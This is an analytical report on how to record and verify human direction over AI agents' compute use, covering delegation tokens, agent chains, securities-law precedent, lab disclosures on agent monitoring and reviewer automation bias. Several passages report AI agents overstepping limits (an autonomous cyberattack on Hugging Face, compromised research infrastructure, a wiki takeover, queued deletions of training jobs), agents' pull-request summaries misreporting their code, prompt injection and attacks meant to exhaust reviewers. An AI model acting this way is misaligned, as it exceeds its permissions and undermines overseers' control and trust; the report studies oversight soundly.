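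Otsuka and colleagues also point out that a certificate identifies the program making a request but doesn't show what the program will do next. An agent with a valid identity can still misread its task or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

### Tokens that name both the person and the software

A better record would name both the researcher and the agent. The usual starting point is OAuth, the standard that lets people allow one app to use their account on another service. The app receives a token, a digital pass that it presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020) describes how a program can trade one token for another, for either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the new token names only the user, so the service receiving it cannot detect that software is acting for her. With delegation, the token names her as the subject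 and the software as the actor.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend this idea to AI agents with three tokens:

1. The user signs in with an identity provider and gets an ID token, as she would for any website.
2. She registers the agent, which gets a token of its own. This holds a unique identifier and may describe the agent's abilities and limitations.
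3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, until when, and how a service can check whether she has withdrawn permission.

A scheduler that received a job from the agent would check all three before accepting it. The log entry could then record the person, the agent and the set of limits. The user signs the delegation token, so it is better evidence of her consent than a token that a server produced for her in the background. But South and colleagues suggest that a vendor could register an agent automatically when the user creates it. If companies automate the signature too, it will show little more than that she has an account.

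The limits can concern resources or tasks. Ordinary software can reliably enforce resource limits, such as which machines an agent may use. Task limits, such as "only experiments on long documents", are much harder to enforce because no fixed list of operations corresponds to the task. South and colleagues recommend building on resource limits. In their proposal, the user describes what she wants in plain language, a language model turns the description into formal rules, and she reviews the result. For compute, this works well for limits on quantity, such as a cap of 250,000 chip-hours, but badly for limits on purpose, because a scheduler can hardly detect purpose any better than a chip's sensors can.

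A job's purpose matters because an AI agent can use hardware for something nobody requested, as researchers have reported in one case involving training hardware. In such a case, a delegation token would identify a person who had asked for something else, and a hurried investigator might hold her responsible for what the agent did.

### Chains of agents

In the example, the researcher delegates to the main agent, which then delegates to eight subagents. Tokens handle the first delegation well but the second badly. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to a person.

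The token exchange standard allows a token to list earlier actors inside the entry for the current one. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that it has no common rules for preserving, extending or checking that list. One company's software might keep the whole list while another's keeps only the last agent. Prasad and colleagues propose six formats, which differ in how much of the list a service can see. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, wants a single consistent way to describe who is acting for whom. Both documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers that lapse after six months unless someone renews them. McGuinness's was due to expire on 1 November 2026 and the other on 17 December.

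If the formats existed, the 500 entries would become more informative in stages:

| Arrangement | Named in each entry | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The researcher | Someone or something used her login |
| Separate agent identities | One of eight subagents | Software submitted the jobs |
| Delegation token with the full chain | The researcher, the main agent and a subagent | She had authorised the agent, which passed the work on |
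| The same, plus a request number | The same, and her request | One instruction led to all 500 entries |

Another rule is that each step in a chain should narrow an agent's permissions and never widen them. This rule alone doesn't cap the total compute the chain can use. Suppose the researcher lets the main agent use 250,000 chip-hours, and it passes the same limit to each of its eight subagents. No subagent has a higher limit than the agent that created it, yet together they could use 2 million chip-hours. To prevent this, the scheduler would have to charge every job in the chain to a single budget.

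Asking the researcher to confirm each job would avoid the problem of chains. One existing method sends a request to the user's phone and issues the token only after she agrees. Otsuka and colleagues consider this unworkable at the speed of autonomous agents, and in the example it would mean 400 requests. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people grant permission without properly checking the request. They would reserve such requests for rare or sensitive actions, which in the example would be the ten large jobs.

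Better records also reduce employees' privacy, because a log that ties every job to a named person shows in detail what that person does at work. Some of this loss is avoidable. South and colleagues discuss credentials that let their holder disclose only selected facts. An outside auditor might learn that an employee with the right to approve large jobs had authorised a workload, without learning who, while the company kept the name in case of an investigation.

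### Work at NIST

In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a project to show companies how existing identity standards apply to agents. The project would cover ways to tell agents from people, link an agent to a specific user, and tie each logged action to the agent that took it. It would also track users' prompts and other data that influenced an agent. These last records may be the most useful evidence of human direction, since the scheduler's log doesn't include prompts.

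The paper consists mostly of questions, including how an agent could log its actions and intent in a tamper-proof form, and how to bind those actions to a human authorisation. The planned work is limited to agents inside organisations, where research jobs start anyway. One suggested example is agents that develop and deploy software.

The listing for a 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), reports over 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and still invites more. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI". There is no practice guide yet.

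In a post based on the comments, NIST says identity systems have had many of these problems for decades. That is fair for shared keys and forgotten accounts, which companies could fix without waiting for a standard. Long chains of agents that create one another within minutes are a newer problem.

### A precedent in securities law

Financial regulators faced a similar problem earlier, when trading algorithms began to make decisions that people used to make. Since January 2018, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/590 has required investment firms to state in their transaction reports whether a person or an algorithm was responsible.

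Article 8 covers the investment decision, which is the choice to buy or sell a particular instrument. If the firm made that choice, for itself or for a client who had given it discretion, the report must identify the person or algorithm that made it. Article 9 covers execution, including the choice of trading venue and the conditions of the order, and the report must separately identify the person or algorithm that decided these. One report can therefore show that a named trader decided to buy a share and an algorithm decided where and how to execute the order.

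The firm must give each set of code or trading strategy that makes up an algorithm its own designation, use it consistently, and never reuse it for another. If several people share an investment decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it fixed in advance. When people and algorithms both take part in execution, the firm uses such criteria to decide which person or algorithm was primarily responsible.

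Years of daily reporting have shown that an industry can record a decision-maker for each transaction in very large volumes, which answers the objection that such a record would be impractical. The reports are much weaker evidence that the recorded names are correct. A firm in which a trader accepts nearly everything an algorithm recommends could still report the trader as the decision-maker, if the criteria allowed it. The report allows only one answer to each question and doesn't record how closely anyone reviewed the decision.

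The reporting rules are under review. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which drafts the technical standards, consulted on amending the regulation in October 2024. In June 2025 it opened a wider inquiry into how to simplify financial reporting and remove duplication.

A similar rule for compute would require two entries for each large workload, one recording who or what decided that it should run and one recording who or what decided how. In the 500-entry example, the researcher decided on all 400 jobs if primary responsibility belongs to whoever gave the instruction. If it belongs to whoever chose the experiments, and she wrote only one sentence, software decided on all of them. A company could fix either criterion in advance and apply it honestly, so a regulator would need to see the criteria along with the entries.

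## What have AI companies disclosed about who directs their compute?

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems. The figures come from internal records, including what agents wrote while they worked, which scheduler logs don't include. Both companies were measuring research automation rather than control over compute, but their accounts also show how people and agents divide the work, which outsiders rarely see.

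### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate a slowdown. The paper covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute.

The first measurement uses a scale from Epoch AI, which split a frontier AI company's research work into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic applied the scale to its own work. 杨 explains in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, that Claude "leads" at level 4, where a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while Claude does most of the work. At level 5, AI would work with no human involvement.

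As of August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level "collaborates" or above, so at least 64% was at "collaborates" itself. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its model development. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 headings, 378 of them in the most specific tier. Claude then investigated how the company carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI contribution.

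Anthropic's scale captures a difference that job logs don't record. If the researcher whose single request led to 400 experiments wrote one sentence and the agent chose the settings, Claude led the work, which would presumably rank lower if she had supplied a table of all 400 settings. But the definition of level 4 assumes supervision, and the grade might not distinguish a researcher who studied every result from one who glanced at the last.

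Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk as AI shifting from collaborating to leading, making more consequential decisions such as which direction research should take. That goes further than the definition, under which people still give the high-level instructions, so 26% is not the share of research whose direction Claude chose.

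The rapid growth since February may partly reflect where the threshold is set. Most of the remaining work is one level below it, so a modest change in how people use Claude could move many tasks above it at once.

Using Claude to grade Claude is also a weakness, though the direction of any bias is hard to predict. Written records omit what people settled in conversation, which would make AI's part look larger than it was. They may also omit jobs that agents started and nobody mentioned.

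The bigger problem for assessing human direction over compute is that Claude's share of tasks may differ greatly from its share of compute. In Google's 2019 records, the largest 1% of jobs used 99% of the processing time. If Anthropic's compute is anywhere near as concentrated, the 26% of tasks that Claude leads could account for almost none of the computing or most of it.

### Thirty thousand agents and fifty transcripts

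杨 reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August. One of the two systems that monitor them examines each action before the agent carries it out, and can block or change it. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

The other system reviews what agents have already done. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. People therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. A small team could read 50 a week carefully, and those may be the ones that matter if the ranking is good. To find out whether the ranking misses serious cases, Anthropic would also need people to read a random sample of the rest.

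These figures describe safety oversight more than who directs compute. 杨 points out that the blocking rate is not the rate at which agents make mistakes or behave dangerously. A filter for dangerous actions would also probably not stop an agent from starting an expensive experiment that nobody wanted, if the agent had permission to use the chips.

### Where one week's compute went

Anthropic's third measurement, covering 13 to 20 July, found that about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety work, according to 杨. Within AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so these percentages don't reflect its whole safety effort.

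Together the two percentages set a rough ceiling on how much research compute AI-driven work used. Call that share s. Safety work within it took 12% of s, which cannot be more than the 6% that all safety work took:

0.12 × s ≤ 0.06, so s ≤ 0.5

AI-driven work would then have used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute, and possibly far less. The calculation holds only if AI-driven work is part of the same total, and news reports differ on what the 12% refers to. The result also depends on what Anthropic counts as AI-driven.

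Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A single week is a small sample at that scale, and one large training run that started or ended that week could have changed the proportions.

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", in a passage that Wheatley quotes. Total compute is verifiable because the cloud suppliers have their own invoices, but the division between safety and other research is much less verifiable because it relies on the company's own labels.

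### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) measures agents' work by time instead of tasks. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. The 3.1 workdays come to 24.8 hours, so about one agent running day and night for each person at work would produce this ratio. It need not mean that every researcher has the equivalent of three extra colleagues.

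Researchers also differ widely in how much they use agents. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

OpenAI reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. It counts both the agents a person starts and the subagents those agents create. The researcher in the 400-experiment example would have nine agents by this count, although she started only one.

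OpenAI sorted the agents' output by task, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. Output in every category has grown since then, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning "still remains a minimal fraction of agent output tokens".

That is only mildly reassuring, because it takes few words to state a decision. Suppose an agent writes 20,000 words of code and then recommends, in 20 words, using ten times as many chips for the next run. Planning makes up 0.1% of its output, yet the recommendation may matter more than the code. People's plans also depend on what they know. If agents run the experiments, analyse the results and watch the training runs, a research lead who sets priorities may be choosing among options that agents have described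 to her. She would then resemble the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

OpenAI's data on individual tasks are better evidence of human involvement. The company used a classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and how long a person would have needed for the same task. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and not at all in the rest. An intervention shows that someone was following the work, while a signature may not. However, correcting a file name presumably counts the same as rejecting the agent's whole approach.

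OpenAI also found that in August each active experimenter ran more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It links the rise to coding agents, but notes that its compute has grown too. Whatever the cause, each experiment now gets less of a researcher's attention, unless researchers have more time for experiments.

### Restricting one model

The most useful part of OpenAI's account is a decision that visibly changed what its chips were doing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in response to an autonomous cyberattack its agents had launched on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. A container is an isolated environment in which a program runs. OpenAI later restored the service with many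 more restrictions.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Some experiments on Astra-class models, OpenAI's newest, went ahead between 20 July and 6 August. Most of the chips allocated to these experiments were for testing the new safety and security measures. An auditor who saw only the model's name and the chip-hours might have concluded that the experiments violated the pause.

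In a second decision, on 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. Preliminary evidence had suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. Over the following week, GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

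These percentages are enough to work out how OpenAI had divided the chips. If Astra-class models had A chips and the others had N, then

0.172 × N = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so N was about 2.9 times A, and Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips. With the total before the restrictions set at 100, the allocation changed roughly as follows:

| Models | Before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
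| Others | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The restrictions freed about 15 chips in every 100, and work on other models took up about 13 of those. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%, which would be hard to notice on an electricity meter or a supplier's invoice. The shift between models is visible because OpenAI keeps records by class of model. The figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed.

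OpenAI announced a restriction, giving its date and the reason for it, and the use of chips changed within a week. This is fairly strong evidence of human direction over Astra, because an executive who only rubber-stamped proposals would have let the work continue. However, OpenAI does not identify who made the decision, and its own chart is the only evidence that the allocation changed.

It is much harder to tell who redirected the freed chips. OpenAI describes the pattern as consistent with substitution and mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the compute. Some researchers may have chosen those uses carefully, but agents may have proposed others, or a scheduler may have started the next jobs in the queue. OpenAI writes that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses", without saying who would channel it.

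Some of the increase may have been recovery from the 20 July shutdown rather than substitution. Teams had been rebuilding their workflows since then, so work on other models would probably have recovered in August even without the Astra restrictions. One week of data is not enough to separate the two effects.

Even so, the episode matters to anyone who hopes to slow AI development by stopping particular projects, since people can halt work on one model and leave total compute almost unchanged. An investigator would need a record of each workload to learn who chose the replacement work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes logging the owner of each research job and the agent that started it, with checks by an outside auditor.

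### Who signs off?

OpenAI says people still choose what its researchers work on and which findings they follow up, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". In Fama and Jensen's terms, people have kept ratification, which means choosing which proposals to carry out. The decision to scale matters most for compute because it commits many chips to an idea that has worked on a small scale.

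The statement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to test it. OpenAI does not say which post or committee decides, how large a run must be to need its approval, or how many proposals people have refused or changed. If only a few flagship runs need approval, the statement could be true even if agents and junior staff decided how most of the chips were used.

OpenAI writes that it now requires stronger evidence throughout training of aligned behaviour, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. If someone must assess that evidence before a run can continue, the company may have a record of decisions to continue, which ordinary job logs lack. OpenAI does not say who assesses the evidence, or whether a run stops automatically if nobody does.

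Neither Anthropic's share prospectus nor the roles that companies assign under the EU's Code of Practice show who approved a given training run.

### How much could an outside evaluator check?

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, has seen more of Anthropic's internal evidence than most outsiders. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed data on model performance, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

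METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If that is right, Anthropic's chip count is no longer enough to understand its progress, and it matters more who decides what the agents do with those chips. But METR was studying speed, so its findings do not confirm the 26% figure or show who approves training runs.

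Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind the estimate. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The terms allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR notes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

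Access of this kind can still expose differences between what a company believes and what it publishes. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but it would have left readers more certain than Anthropic was.

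METR has disagreed with Anthropic on other points. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. One of its criticisms was that an internal survey in the report provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's September measurement uses work records instead of employees' estimates, which avoids some of the survey's problems.

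OpenAI says it needs to protect security and proprietary information, a reason for confidentiality similar to Anthropic's. Both are sensible reasons to withhold details of training methods. Someone who favours a slowdown has an extra reason to accept Anthropic's, since leaked methods would help Anthropic's competitors move faster. But they are much weaker reasons to withhold who has authority. A competitor would gain little from knowing which job title can approve a run of 10^26 operations, or how many proposed runs a company turned down last quarter. Allocation data are more sensitive, but OpenAI published the changes for Astra as percentages, without revealing the size of its fleet.

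The companies also have commercial reasons to prefer some figures to others. OpenAI repeats the 3.1 ratio, along with the statement that people set research priorities, in a business essay about how more capable AI expands what customers can afford to do. A high ratio helps to sell agents, and the statement about people makes it less alarming. Omissions are harder to detect than flattering figures. Fortune reported that in the week before OpenAI published its account, evidence emerged that a different group of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

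Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like those Anthropic published in September. With that access, they could also compare a sample of large jobs with the approvals and conversations behind them. How much the public learned would depend on what Anthropic allowed the evaluators to publish.

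## Why do people approve work without examining it?

OpenAI's statement that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems means little unless those people examine what they approve. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves her subordinate's proposals because refusing them would leave her worse off. Experiments and court records point to other causes, several of which become stronger when an AI agent writes the proposals.

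### Trust in automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation instead of checking it. It leads people to follow bad advice and to miss problems when the machine raises no alarm. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments, found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. People were most likely to stop monitoring an automated system when other tasks competed for their attention, as they normally do for a research lead.

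The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. With wrong suggestions, even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms, although they had the images in front of them. Radiologists might lose trust over time in a real product that was wrong this often.

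An approver who doesn't know enough should say so and send the proposal back. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline. The researchers chose details that their AI system almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence more than doubled.

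Film trivia differs greatly from professional work, and evidence from a working clinic is more encouraging. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians received a chatbot's report on each patient and others did not. A classifier could distinguish the two groups' clinical notes only slightly better than chance, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot, though some may have ignored it. But physicians see their patients in person, whereas a research lead may know an experiment only from the agent's proposal. This difference matters because people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

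### More requests than a person can read

A reviewer who passes 400 requests in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each, and less if she takes a break or does any other work. The agent in the earlier example submitted 400 experiments after a single instruction. If it takes ten minutes to examine an experiment properly, she can examine 48 of them, or 12%. In general,

largest share examined = reviewing time ÷ (number of requests × time needed for each)

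Agents increase the number of requests without adding reviewing time. A reviewer with 400 requests in a day could give the ten largest jobs 40 minutes each, which would leave about 12 seconds for each of the other 390. This would be a sensible use of her day, since those ten jobs account for 98% of the cost, but the company's records would then contain 390 approvals that provide almost no evidence of human direction.

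People decide quickly even when they have no time limit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per request, and allowed 40.3% of the excessive actions.

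Not all of these approvals were careless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Another group could set rules in advance for whether the agent could take each kind of action, could not take it, or had to ask first. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so approvers' sense of control is poor evidence that they have it.

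Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

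Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that checker the default, and the testers might have been more careful with their own files. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so low stakes do not easily explain why testers refused less often as they saw more prompts.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, almost half said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that reading every request defeats the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or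 gain extra privileges. Giving those requests more attention is reasonable, provided developers can tell from the request what it would do.

### Judging a proposal by the proposer's own account

Requests for approval are often unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. Similarly, a request to run a training script may not show that it will occupy 800 chips for a day.

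An approver can read a summary instead of examining the work, but the agent requesting approval has usually written that summary. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' descriptions of their proposed code changes with the code itself. In 406 of 23,247 proposals (1.7%), the description was seriously inconsistent with the code, most often because it claimed changes that the agent had not made. Developers accepted 28.3% of these proposals, compared with 80.0% of the rest, so misleading summaries do not always win approval. However, these developers could compare the summary with the code.

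Doctors who correct machine-written notes have a similar advantage because they were at the consultation. *For the record*, a review of this technology, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be the hardest errors to find, since the reviewer has to notice what is missing. A research lead who did not help design an experiment would have particular trouble noticing that the agent had left out a cheaper alternative.

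More explanation from the agent may not help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Approval forms also normally put the proposal first, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

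Someone could also exploit these habits on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Loss of skill

Even an approver with enough time and the raw data needs the skill to judge the data, and people can lose that skill when a machine does the work. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas. When doctors worked without the AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain part of the fall, but the timing fits a loss of skill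 within months.

Research leads need to be able to tell when an experiment is badly designed or a result is too good to be true. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, suggests that this knowledge matters. Users whom a classifier rated as experts in the task reached a verified success in 15% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 4% for novices. Across all sessions, most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, so a lead may need only a working knowledge of the field to steer an agent. Chan and colleagues' warning about researchers who give up hands-on work is therefore most serious for those who never did any.

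### Penalties for delay

Employers sometimes leave approvers no practical way to check. In many US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home and supports its case with an affidavit in which an employee swears from personal knowledge to facts such as the size of the debt. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed around 10,000 documents a month and had no personal knowledge of much of what he swore to. Over 21 eight-hour working days, that is about one document a minute if he did nothing else.

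GMAC halted evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large lenders soon paused foreclosures too. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses. The affidavits had looked proper, and the practice came to light only when homeowners' lawyers questioned Stephan under oath. Federal bank regulators later sampled foreclosure files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. Unexamined approvals can therefore be right most of the time, but these gave no protection to a homeowner whose lender had made a mistake.

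In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a similar practice at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. An algorithm flagged claims for treatments that were not on an approved list for the diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Internal records showed that they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

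Cigna's incentives favoured speed. It sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many claims they had cleared. Former executives said an individual review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims were worth, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payments for routine screenings. The Hospitalist reported that two members of Cigna's health plans later sued in California, alleging that the company had not reviewed claims properly.

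A high refusal rate doesn't prove that requests were examined carefully either. Signers at both companies followed the outcome already set by the process, which was to deny requests at Cigna and to foreclose at the other company.

In computing, approvers are under pressure to say yes. If 50,000 chips sit idle while a research lead reads a proposal, each day costs $2.4 million, and everyone can see that she caused the delay. If she approves a badly designed run, the waste may not become apparent for months, if ever, and she will probably share the blame with the people who proposed it.

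### Do experienced users stop checking?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often as they got used to it. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

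People may stop checking, and later figures support this explanation. In August, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure that Salerno and colleagues cite. It also reported that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or set Claude Code to run shell commands without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The approval rate proves little by itself, since a careful reviewer would approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. The test with dangerous commands is better evidence because everyone should have refused them.

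Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only about 20% of those about how to do it. People seem to focus their attention on the decisions where it has the most effect.

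The evidence on plans is much stronger than that on interruptions. Only about a third of the time did users interrupt to correct Claude or supply missing technical information, and 17% of the time they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may also work for longer in each turn, which gives the user more time to interrupt, so interruptions per turn could rise without anyone watching more closely. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it.

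People also can't watch work that runs while they are away. Nuro, which Anthropic presents as a successful user of automatic checks, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code in the morning. A reviewer can reject bad code, but she can't recover the chip-hours the agents have used. People therefore keep more control over compute if the plan they approve limits how much the agents can use, as in the signed budget described earlier.

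Automated checks may prevent more damage than tired reviewers do. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The automated checker flagged the commands before they ran. A log of this episode would show one piece of software blocking another's commands, which is good evidence of safety but very little evidence of human direction.

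### Oversight rules and misplaced blame

Many laws require a person to review automated decisions because of the risks they pose. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, for reasons that include automation bias. Green also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and for vendors and officials to avoid responsibility for the results.

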